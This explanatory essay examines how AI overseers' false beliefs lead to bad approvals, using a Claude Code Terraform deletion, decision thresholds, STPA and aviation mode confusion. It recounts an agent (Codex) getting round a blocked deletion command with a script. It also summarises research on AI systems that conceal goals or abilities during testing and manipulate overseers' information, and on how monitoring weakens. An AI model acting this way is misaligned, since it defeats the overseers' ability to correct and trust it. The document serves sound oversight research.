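# Overseers acting on mistaken beliefs about the AI systems they supervise

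## Overseers' beliefs and the decisions that rest on them

Human oversight means having people watch what an AI system does and step in before it causes harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and developers who let AI agents run commands on real computers often keep some form of it, sometimes with a second program doing part of the monitoring. Overseers decide whether to step in based on what they believe about the system. If those beliefs are wrong, even an alert, honest overseer who follows procedure may allow a destructive action or stop a harmless one.

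Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, nearly lost years of course data in this way. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website from a new laptop. Both sites shared one configuration in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records the resources it manages in a state file. He had forgotten that the state file was still on his old computer, and without it Terraform started to build a hundred resources where he expected five or six. He stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied the real state file across in a zip archive, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. The agent then proposed running a single command, terraform destroy, instead of deleting the leftovers one at a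 time. That seemed sensible to him, so he let it go ahead, and the command deleted the live site and its database.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on a software vendor's website, Grigorev recalls that he saw the command run but did not know the state file had changed. He stayed calm for a while afterwards because he assumed he could restore the backup that ran every night at 2 a.m., but Amazon's cloud service had deleted the backups together with the database. Amazon still had a hidden copy, which its staff took 24 hours to make available.

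The deletion had other causes besides Grigorev's mistaken belief. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, and he later wrote that he had over-relied on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). He also admits that he could have checked whether the clean-up was finished. Still, a prompt would have shown him the same command, and he had already agreed to it. He knew the tool, which he teaches, and was wrong about only one fact, the contents of a folder. He told Rootly that he would never have unpacked the production state there and then run destroy if he had been working by hand.

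### Overseers, process models and feedback

An *overseer* is a person or program that can approve, stop, correct or defer to an AI system's actions. Much of the literature reserves the word for people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. But programs now make the same kinds of decisions, and they too can act on mistaken beliefs.

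In the systems-theoretic analysis of accidents, that picture is called a *process model*. It is what a controller, human or machine, takes to be true of the system it controls. A person's process model is called a *mental model*, and a program's may be just a handful of numbers. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller that sits between an AI agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the controller chooses whether to run it directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask for clarification, seek approval or abstain. The controller can't observe the true probability that the call is invalid or the true consequence if it is, so it estimates both as it runs. The paper uses separate symbols for the true values and the estimates, and its routing rules use only the estimates. When an estimate is far from the true value, the controller is acting on a mistaken process model, as Grigorev was.

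The *feedback channel* is everything through which the overseer learns about the system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a data flow diagram, in which operating data come from the AI system, feedback and reports come from its users, and oversight software turns the operating data into decision support. The channel also includes an agent's own account of its work, on which Grigorev relied heavily. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can fail because the relevant cue is unavailable, because the overseer does not detect it, or because the overseer detects it but misreads it. Grigorev says only that he did not notice the unpacking, so it is unclear whether his screen showed it.

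### What overseers believe and what they decide

A *capability belief* concerns what the AI system can and cannot do. Grigorev retells a social media post about a developer who had blocked a deletion command, after which OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a Python script that did the same thing. In that account, the developer believed that the agent could not delete files without the command. Grigorev's trust in his backups was also a capability belief, because it concerned how much the agent's command could destroy.

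A *state belief* concerns what the system is doing now, has done, or has permission to do. His belief about the state file was one of these. (That both use the word "state" is a coincidence of Terraform's vocabulary.)

A *reliability belief* concerns how often, and in which cases, the system is right or safe. Gaube and colleagues develop the example of a radiologist who works with a tool that flags bleeding on head scans. She will have some idea of how often the tool misses a bleed, and perhaps of which ones it misses. She can be right about the overall rate but still be mistaken about which bleeds the tool tends to miss.

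Overseers use such beliefs to make three sorts of decision. *Approval* means judging a particular action before it takes effect. *Intervention* means stopping or correcting a system that is already acting. *Deference* means letting the system act without judging the particular action. These correspond roughly to a familiar scheme that places the human in, on or over the loop. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a lawyer's version in which the human in the loop approves output and the human on the loop monitors and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. According to the same work, monitoring on the loop needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. Grigorev had such a signal when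 Terraform planned a hundred resources, and he intervened, but a few steps later he approved an action that looked ordinary.

### Failures that are not false beliefs

Oversight also fails for reasons that have little to do with anyone's beliefs. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to decide well), self-control, and fitting intentions. False beliefs and ignorance are both failures of epistemic access, but an overseer who knows she is missing information can look for it, whereas Grigorev, who held a false belief, had no reason to look.

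A rough way to distinguish false beliefs from an overseer's other failures is to ask whether correcting the belief, and nothing else, would change the decision. This works well enough in clear cases. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone whose mind drifts while he watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A better belief about the vehicles would not have made him pay attention.

It can be hard to tell a mistaken belief from inattention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer who has reached the three-hundredth approval of routine actions by a coding agent and, tired and used to clicking "Approve", lets a malicious one through. Her mistake looks like inattention, but it may also rest on a belief, because 299 harmless requests lead a person to expect that the next will be harmless too. A warning that corrected this belief would probably also make her more alert, so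 asking whether the correction would change her decision doesn't clearly separate the two causes. It helps to imagine her rested instead. If she would still approve without reading because she is sure that such requests are always fine, her decision rests on a belief.

A stop button that does not work, which Sterz and colleagues count among "pseudo-options", combines a lack of authority with a false belief. The person who presses it cannot stop the machine with it but believes she can. If a mains switch is within reach, the false belief keeps her from using it, and if there is no switch, a true belief would change nothing. The AI Act treats authority separately from knowledge, requiring organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

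An overseer can make a real decision even when she has little time. Sterz and colleagues count it as a decision when an overseer sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Suppose instead that she reacts late because she thought the robot's arm was parked. She had little time, but she would have reacted sooner with a correct belief. If the arm had moved faster than any human could react, lack of time alone would have caused the failure.

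Of the other reasons overseers make bad decisions, bad aims are the hardest to tell from mistaken beliefs, since people can adopt a belief because it suits them. An overseer of a university admissions system clearly has bad aims if he overrides it out of racism whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. Another overseer might make the same overrides because he believes that the system inflates those applicants' scores. He is acting on a false belief if accurate figures would change his decisions, but if he would look for another reason to continue, his aims are bad and the belief is a pretext.

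Overseers can also disagree without any of them holding a false belief. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which were too risky to run without a human check (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that disagreement may come from mistakes of fact, but two people can agree on every fact about an action and still differ over how much risk is acceptable.

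### When to approve

A simple decision rule shows how a false belief turns into a wrong decision. Suppose that an overseer must approve or block a single action. Let q be the probability that the action is harmful, given everything the overseer has seen. Wrongly approving a harmful action costs L, wrongly blocking a harmless one costs B, and correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then has an expected loss of qL, and blocking has an expected loss of (1 − q)B. Approval is the better choice when qL is smaller than (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

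q < B/(L + B).

Doctors know this as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* presents Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If blocking replaces treatment, with L as the benefit and B as the harm, the two formulas are the same. Software gates for AI agents now use similar rules. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), the gate lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining, and both the expected loss and the probability of harm are within set limits.

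The overseer does not observe q. She starts from a prior rate r, the share of such actions that are harmful, and adjusts it for the evidence about this one. The weight of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence would be if the action were harmful, divided by how probable it would be if the action were harmless. By Bayes' rule the odds of harm after the evidence equal the prior odds, r/(1 − r), times the likelihood ratio. The overseer should therefore block when

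likelihood ratio > ((1 − r)/r) × (B/L).

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the same expression, with payoffs in place of losses, as the best criterion for a person working without an automated aid.

Suppose L = 99 and B = 1, so that the loss from wrongly approving an action is 99 times the loss from wrongly blocking one, and the overseer should approve only if q is below 1 in 100. If one action in 200 is harmful, the overseer should block when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds 199/99, or about 2. Now suppose an action comes with evidence that has a likelihood ratio of 10, perhaps an odd file path or a warning from a monitor. The overseer should block it. The action is still probably harmless, since q has risen only to about 4.8 percent, but approving it has an expected loss of 4.7, compared with 0.95 for blocking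 it.

Another overseer sees the same evidence, weighs it equally well and cares just as much about harm, but mistakenly believes that only one action in 10,000 is harmful. Reasoning correctly from that belief, she sets her bar at 9,999/99, or 101, and approves the action. Even a second, independent warning as strong as the first would bring the ratio only to 100, so she has no reason to run a further check.

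Overestimating how often actions are harmful also leads to wrong decisions. An overseer who believes that one action in ten is harmful sets the bar at 9/99, about 0.09. Suppose the evidence is ten times as probable for a harmless action as for a harmful one, so that the ratio is 0.1. That is just above his bar, so he blocks the action. At the true rate, the probability of harm would be about 1 in 2,000, and he should approve it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a similar risk in the law itself. The Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. If overseers systematically overcorrect for this tendency, the paper warns, they could become biased against AI output.

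In the rule, beliefs about reliability set r, as in the two errors above. Beliefs about capability also affect r, because an overseer who thinks that an agent cannot reach the production database will expect few harmful actions from it. They also set L. Grigorev, for example, thought that the worst outcome was a short outage followed by a restore. If an overseer puts L at 9 when it is really 99, her bar at the true rate of one in 200 is 22, and evidence with a ratio of 10, which would have stopped her with the correct L, is not enough.

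State beliefs determine which action the overseer is judging. Depending on the state file in use, "terraform destroy" would delete either just duplicates or a business's data. Grigorev's judgement was reasonable for the action he had in mind, and better estimates of r or L for that action would not have prevented the loss.

An overseer's beliefs about the feedback channel determine the likelihood ratio they assign to its output. In a numerical example by Douer and Meyer, a warning system flags 69 percent of true signals and 7 percent of harmless cases. If the signals are harmful actions, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.69/0.07, or about 10. An overseer who believes that the system flags 40 percent of harmless cases will put the ratio at 1.7, below the bar of 2, and approve the action. When the system is silent, the ratio is 0.31/0.93, or one third. If one action in 20 is harmful, the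 bar is 0.19, so silence is not enough to justify approval. But an overseer who believes that the system catches 99 percent of harmful actions will put the ratio for silence at about 0.01 and approve every action that the system doesn't flag.

Some evidence barely changes the odds. Nolan quotes David Loker, a vice president at the code review company CodeRabbit, on AI-written code that looked perfectly valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's systems and would have taken down its database. Code with faults like these is about as likely to look clean as sound code is, so a clean appearance has a likelihood ratio near 1. A reviewer who takes it as strong reassurance is mistaken about how much the code's appearance reveals about whether it is sound.

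An overseer who defers to an AI system has only her prior to go on. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a human who must decide in advance whether to oversee, without seeing a relevant fact that the AI system knows. Letting the system act gains g if the fact is favourable and loses h if it is not, while overseeing reduces the payoff by k. In the simplest version of the model, she oversees only if her prior probability of the bad case is above (g + k)/(g + h). With k = 0, this is the same threshold as before, B/(L + B). If g = 1 and h = 99, raising k from 0 to 1 doubles the threshold from 1 to 2 percent. When her prior is below the threshold, the AI system in the model never asks her anything, because asking would reduce the payoff and she would not step in anyway. If her prior is too low, she therefore also misses questions that might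 have made her doubt it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers can rarely observe an overseer's beliefs directly, but they can observe which actions the overseer approved or rejected. They usually analyse these decisions with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily the observer reports one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI output.

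For an overseer, the signal is a harmful or wrong action. Rejecting one is a hit, and letting one through is a *miss*. Rejecting a harmless or correct action is a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity*, written d', is how well the overseer tells bad actions from good ones. The *decision criterion* is how strong the evidence of a problem must be before the overseer rejects. If H is the hit rate, FA the false-alarm rate and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states them, are

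d' = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)).

A d' of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell good actions from bad ones. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to reject actions, and a negative c means the overseer rejects them readily. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same convention for AI models that check other models' work. Douer and Meyer's warning system, with 69 percent hits and 7 percent false alarms, has a d' of 2.0 and a c of about 0.5. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad actions. Under that assumption, the bar on the likelihood ratio equals e raised to the power d' × c.

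The table shows what each of the three overseers in the worked example would do over 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. Each overseer has a d' of 2, with L = 99 and B = 1 as before. The last row shows a system with no overseer.

| Believed rate of harmful actions | Bar on the likelihood ratio | Misses | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (true) | 2 | 13 | 882 | 2,157 |
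| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 45 | 5 | 4,482 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 5,760 | 5,829 |
| No overseer, everything approved | none | 50 | 0 | 4,950 |

All three overseers are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. The trusting overseer, who believes that harm is very rare, reduces the loss by less than a tenth compared with having no overseer, and the suspicious one increases it. Other values of L, B and d' would change these figures considerably, and with a large enough L the suspicious overseer would do much better than the trusting one.

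A measured criterion does not show which belief produced it. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers interpret cues according to their prior beliefs and how bad they consider errors and interventions to be. A reviewer who lets nearly everything through may think that harm is rare or that it is minor, and her hits and false alarms will look the same either way. To separate the two, an experimenter has to ask her how often she thinks harm occurs, or fix L and B by paying her according to outcomes.

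False state beliefs tend to affect d' instead. Grigorev could not tell a destroy command that would remove duplicates from one that would remove his production site, so his d' for that distinction was close to zero. Changing his criterion could have protected him only if it made him refuse every destroy command, including the harmless ones.

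## False process models in accident analysis

Engineers dealt with false process models in accident investigations long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, made them part of a general theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system did not keep it within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as designed. Older methods look for a failed part and the chain of events that followed.

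### Accidents without a broken part

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for engineers, describe control as a loop. A *controller*, either a person or a machine, must keep a *controlled process* safe. It sends commands through an *actuator*, such as the motor that turns a valve, and learns what happened through a *sensor*. It chooses commands by applying a *control algorithm*, which for a person means procedures and decision rules, to its process model. Grigorev's rule, to delete the duplicates and leave production alone, was sound, but he applied it to a false process model of the agent's folder.

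Software can go wrong in the same way. In Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999, the software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The legs' sensitive sensors gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. These signals were predictable, but the software's requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The team had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. None of the sensors or engines had failed, so more reliable ones would not have helped.

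In a less serious case, rental cars stopped a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had fitted them with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Riding on a ferry triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model may be wrong. The controller may receive incorrect feedback. It may receive correct feedback but misinterpret or ignore it, as when locked wheels show zero speed while the aircraft is still moving. The feedback may arrive late or not at all. Finally, the designers may never have provided the feedback the controller needs.

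### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the system's capacity.

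The plant's owner had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. But the lamp showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators also mistakenly cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water. A gauge showed a high water level in one tank, and they took this to mean that the reactor had too much water. If they had left the pumps on, or closed a backup valve, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience.

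A presidential commission investigated the accident, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a copy of its report. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The panel displayed pressure and temperature, but it had no direct indication that the combination meant the cooling water was turning into steam. The operators had no specific training in the dangers of that condition.

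Two of the four reasons for a wrong process model fit the lamp. The operators could be said to have misinterpreted correct feedback, since the power really was off, or to have lacked the feedback they needed, the position of the valve. The choice matters because the first diagnosis leads to retraining the operators and the second to putting a sensor on the valve. The presidential commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor, but it traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, unlearned lessons and the design of the control room. It concluded that these deficiencies made such an accident "eventually inevitable". Leveson and Thomas warn designers that a controller often assumes its last command worked, especially when no feedback shows whether it did.

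The valve failure at Three Mile Island was minor, but the operators' false beliefs turned it into an accident that cost an estimated one to two billion dollars.

Officials then made the opposite error and overestimated the danger. Two days after the accident, some at the NRC misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation. Over the weekend, others wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel was about to explode. The commission found that the accident's most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, and that NRC officials had added to the public's anxiety.

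### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a STAMP-based method for finding such problems before an accident. Its four steps can be illustrated with a developer who approves a coding agent's commands.

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and identify the *hazards*, which are the system states that would lead to those losses under the worst conditions. Here they want to prevent the loss of customer data, and the hazard is that the agent can change or delete production data that nobody could restore.

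They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each controller gets. The developer controls the agent, which controls the database. Approvals pass down the diagram, while logs, database status and the agent's reports pass up. Sometimes the diagram alone shows that a controller lacks the feedback to make a safe decision.

In the third step the analysts take each command in the diagram and look for *unsafe control actions*, decisions that lead to a hazard in a given context. These come in four types:

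- failing to give a command that is needed;
- giving a command that causes a hazard;
- giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long.

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as pressing a brake. Pilots training in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking the brake pedals, although the same pedals did not break in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary.

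Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes, such as a false process model, a bad procedure or a broken controller. They also look for cases in which a controller gives the right command but nothing carries it out.

Leveson and Thomas insist on keeping beliefs out of the third step. Analysts should describe the true state there, as in "the developer approves a deletion while the agent is connected to production", and leave what the developer believed to the fourth step. Several beliefs, or carelessness, could lead to the same unsafe approval.

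The table gives one example of each type. Approval of a single command has no duration, so the last row uses a standing permission instead.

| Type | Unsafe control action | False belief behind it | Feedback that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The developer refuses the agent's request to make a backup before a risky update, when last night's backup has failed | A fresh backup exists | Time and result of the last backup, shown beside the request |
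| Given | The developer approves the deletion of all tables while the agent is connected to production | The agent is connected to the test database | Name of the connected database, read from the live connection |
| Wrong time or order | The developer approves the deletion of an old table before the agent has finished copying it | The copy is complete | Row counts from both tables |
| Too long | The developer leaves permission to write to production in force after the update is finished | The permission ended with the task | A list of the access the agent still has, tested against the database |

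The source of the feedback matters as much as its content. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which a controller changes an agent's permissions but the agent keeps its access through an earlier credential. A settings page would show that the permission had ended, just as the lamp at Three Mile Island suggested that the valve had shut. The developer needs to know whether the database would still accept the agent's commands.

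Besides better feedback, another remedy is to enforce safety constraints. In STPA, analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, such as "the developer must not approve a deletion while the agent is connected to production". A tool that blocks such deletions would enforce the constraint whatever the developer believed.

### False beliefs about the AI itself

All four beliefs in the table are state beliefs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds six ways a human controller can be wrong about the AI system itself. In one example, a hypothetical intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings, while human controllers check samples of what it flagged and what it ignored.

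Three of the six concern the AI system's goals. The objective used in training may differ from the intended one. Suppose the agency wanted an agent that finds real plots but rewarded it for agreeing with analysts' past decisions. The two objectives give the same results on old cases but different results on a kind of plot that the analysts always missed. Alternatively, the training objective may be right, but the system may have learned a different goal that testing did not reveal. Or the system may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved well to conceal its goal until it was less likely to be caught.

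If a system with the wrong goal is as likely to pass a test as one with the right goal, even a hundred passes give the overseer no evidence about which goal the system has. The agency could deal with its badly chosen training objective by testing the agent on plots that past analysts missed, but an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass that test too.

An overseer may also be wrong about what a system can do. An overseer who underestimates a system, perhaps because new abilities emerged or because the system hid some abilities during testing, may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker one. An overseer who overestimates it may give it work it cannot do.

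The sixth failure is an outdated belief about the AI system's reliability. The environment changes, the system performs badly in the new conditions, and monitoring misses this. The agency's figures on missed threats might have been accurate for the slang suspects used last year but wrong for this year's.

Beliefs about an agent's goals are harder to classify as beliefs about capability, state or reliability. They affect an overseer's decisions mostly by changing how reliable she thinks the agent is, because an overseer who is convinced that an agent has the goals she intended will expect few harmful actions from it.

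### Delays, outsiders and drift

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents, mostly written by AI developers, and applied STPA and two related methods.

One unsafe control action they identify is a safety team shutting down an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This can happen when an alert sits in a queue and the team wrongly believes that all is well. But the team may also receive the alert at once, understand it correctly and then have to wait for permission to act. Better information would not help in that case, because the team's belief is already correct.

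Such delays are realistic. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring, in which review happens within about 30 minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends. A warning may therefore reach the person reviewing the agent's code after the code is already in use.

Regulators also need a process model of both the company and its agents, and much of their feedback is what the company publishes. Carlucci and colleagues examined published safety frameworks and laws using a method for finding gaps in a planned control system. They found nobody named to maintain the policy on what the agent may access, assess catastrophic risk, pause or restrict the model, or report incidents. They did find a named officer who could allow a model into internal use before a full audit, but none with the authority to scale its use back.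 The companies may have people who do all these things, but outsiders cannot check, so a regulator who believes that a company would pause a dangerous model has little evidence for it.

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

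- *Correlated drift.* Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety, so a problem that one safeguard misses is more likely to get past the rest.
- *Model swap.* The company installs a new model overnight, while its monitors remain tuned to the old one.
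- *Codebase saturation.* The agent's code gradually becomes the standard against which people and tests judge its later code. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests come to share it.
- *Rationale-anchored review.* Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and end up confirming what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect even careful reviewers.

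The patterns are plausible hypotheses, not observations, because the method was designed for watching how people actually work and the authors had only documents. In each case, people rely on a check that is weaker than they think. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar risk in regulation, where people may conclude after a period without accidents that the rules were unnecessary, when in fact they had been lucky.

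### Objections to the approach

STPA does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Leveson and Thomas defend this on the grounds that STPA looks for the worst case, so analysts should list an unsafe control action even when an existing safeguard would usually stop it from causing harm. They also argue that calculations based on the failure rates of parts assume random failures, which describes software and people poorly. They mention a battery manufacturer that expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but had two aircraft batteries malfunction within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there have been no catastrophic cases of loss of control over AI from which to calculate a rate, and that tests of a model's inclination to cause one are still immature.

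These are good reasons to distrust invented numbers, but an overseer still has to decide what to check first. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help produce about 250 scenarios from seven control actions, then grouped them into about 30 types. They left the ranking to people with access to a company's incident records. STPA does not provide the rate or cost of harm that the approval rule requires, but it shows which figures are worth collecting. For example, a company could search its logs for cases where developers approved a deletion on the wrong database.

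Hindsight is a different problem, because after almost any accident someone can find a false belief whose correction would have prevented it, and call that belief the cause. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island is obvious now, but the operators had to recognise it among more than 100 alarms. A fairer question is what people could have known beforehand. In this case they could have known a good deal, since the valve had stuck before and, according to the commission, people within the NRC had warned that operators might respond wrongly to certain small leaks.

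STPA is less prone to hindsight bias because analysts can use it before a system is built. Leveson and Thomas report comparisons in which it found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. In some of them, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. That would be strong evidence, but it comes from the method's own developers, and their handbook gives no figures. The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

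Analysts may also be too quick to attribute human error to a false belief. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, argues that STPA needs more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. Montes's extension separates whether information was available, whether the operator detected it, what process model the operator held, what they decided and what they did. Failing to notice a lamp would need a different remedy from misunderstanding it.

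The most important limitation for AI, which Barrett and colleagues state themselves, is that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its designers intend. Half of their list consists of false beliefs about goals, and STPA can identify such a belief as dangerous but offers no way to find out whether it is false. A better sensor solves this problem for a stuck valve, but an AI system, unlike a valve, might behave differently because someone is measuring it. Barrett and colleagues consider a scenario in which an AI manipulates the information its overseers receive. They think that methods for examining a model's internal workings are better suited to development than to everyday operation, so the person supervising a running system has to judge its goals mainly from its behaviour.

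Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work for AI systems far more capable than today's. They suggest that even if such a system were uncontrollable, trying to model its control structure could be useful, because the attempt might show the designers that they should not build it.

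## Mistaking the mode an automated system is in

Aviation researchers have spent decades studying one kind of false belief about a system's state, in which a pilot thinks the autopilot is doing one job while it is set to do another. A *mode* is one of the ways the same machine can behave. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" to start a film. When the phone rings, he presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still sending its commands to the video recorder. The remote has no display, so he has to remember which button he pressed last.

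His useless press is a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken in another. *Mode confusion* is acting as if an automated system were in one mode when it is in another, which includes doing nothing when the real mode calls for action. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes an even broader engineering definition that also covers crews who know which mode they are in but do not fully understand what the automation does in it.

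Mistaking the mode an automated system is in often leads to an *automation surprise*. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term for situations in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

### Modes that change without a command

The viewer could in principle keep track of his remote's mode, because it changes only when he presses a button. Early cockpit automation worked the same way. According to *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), newer systems also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or to stop the pilot from putting it into an unsafe condition. A pilot who remembers every command he gave can therefore still be wrong about the mode. He can also get into trouble just by failing to step in.

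Degani once lost track of the mode his car's cruise control was in. On a rainy night he set it to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal to coast down the ramp. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car lurched forward into an empty intersection. Andre and Degani point out that knowing the system perfectly would not have helped a driver who had forgotten setting the speed. The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was waiting to take over or was switched on with no speed set.

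A command can also change the mode as a side effect. The Airbus that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 had three ways to enter a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores altitude limits programmed earlier. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was that close, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or to look for one. The crew did not discover the change until ten seconds before impact.

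Most such mode changes end less badly. Rosenkrans retells a 2007 report from the captain of a Boeing 737 that flew through another aircraft's wake. The turbulence knocked the autopilot out of the mode that was holding the selected heading, and neither pilot noticed until air traffic control gave them a corrected heading. The captain estimated the total deviation at about 70 degrees. In another report from that year, a first officer accidentally put the aircraft into a climb while cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe.

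Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discovered their mistake from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the mode displays. For example, they noticed when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover.

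Cockpit displays announce mode changes. Boeing's briefly show a green box around the new mode, yet researchers at the company reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of these changes. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered changes to the autopilot's vertical mode that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

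Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, writes that people who supervise automation still struggle to know when to take over (Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*). He also believes that Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983, was probably lost partly because its pilots did not realise that the autopilot was still holding a heading and had never switched to following the programmed route.

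### Testing pilots in the simulator

Sarter and Woods studied what pilots understood about the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had considerable airline experience on the type, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control while an observer recorded what each pilot did.

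The researchers had built tasks and failures into the simulated flight that a pilot could handle only by knowing what the automation was doing or was about to do. They also asked the pilots questions during quiet stretches, without stopping the simulator. Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine work such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in less common situations.

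| Probe | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 left out disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the take-off roll | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
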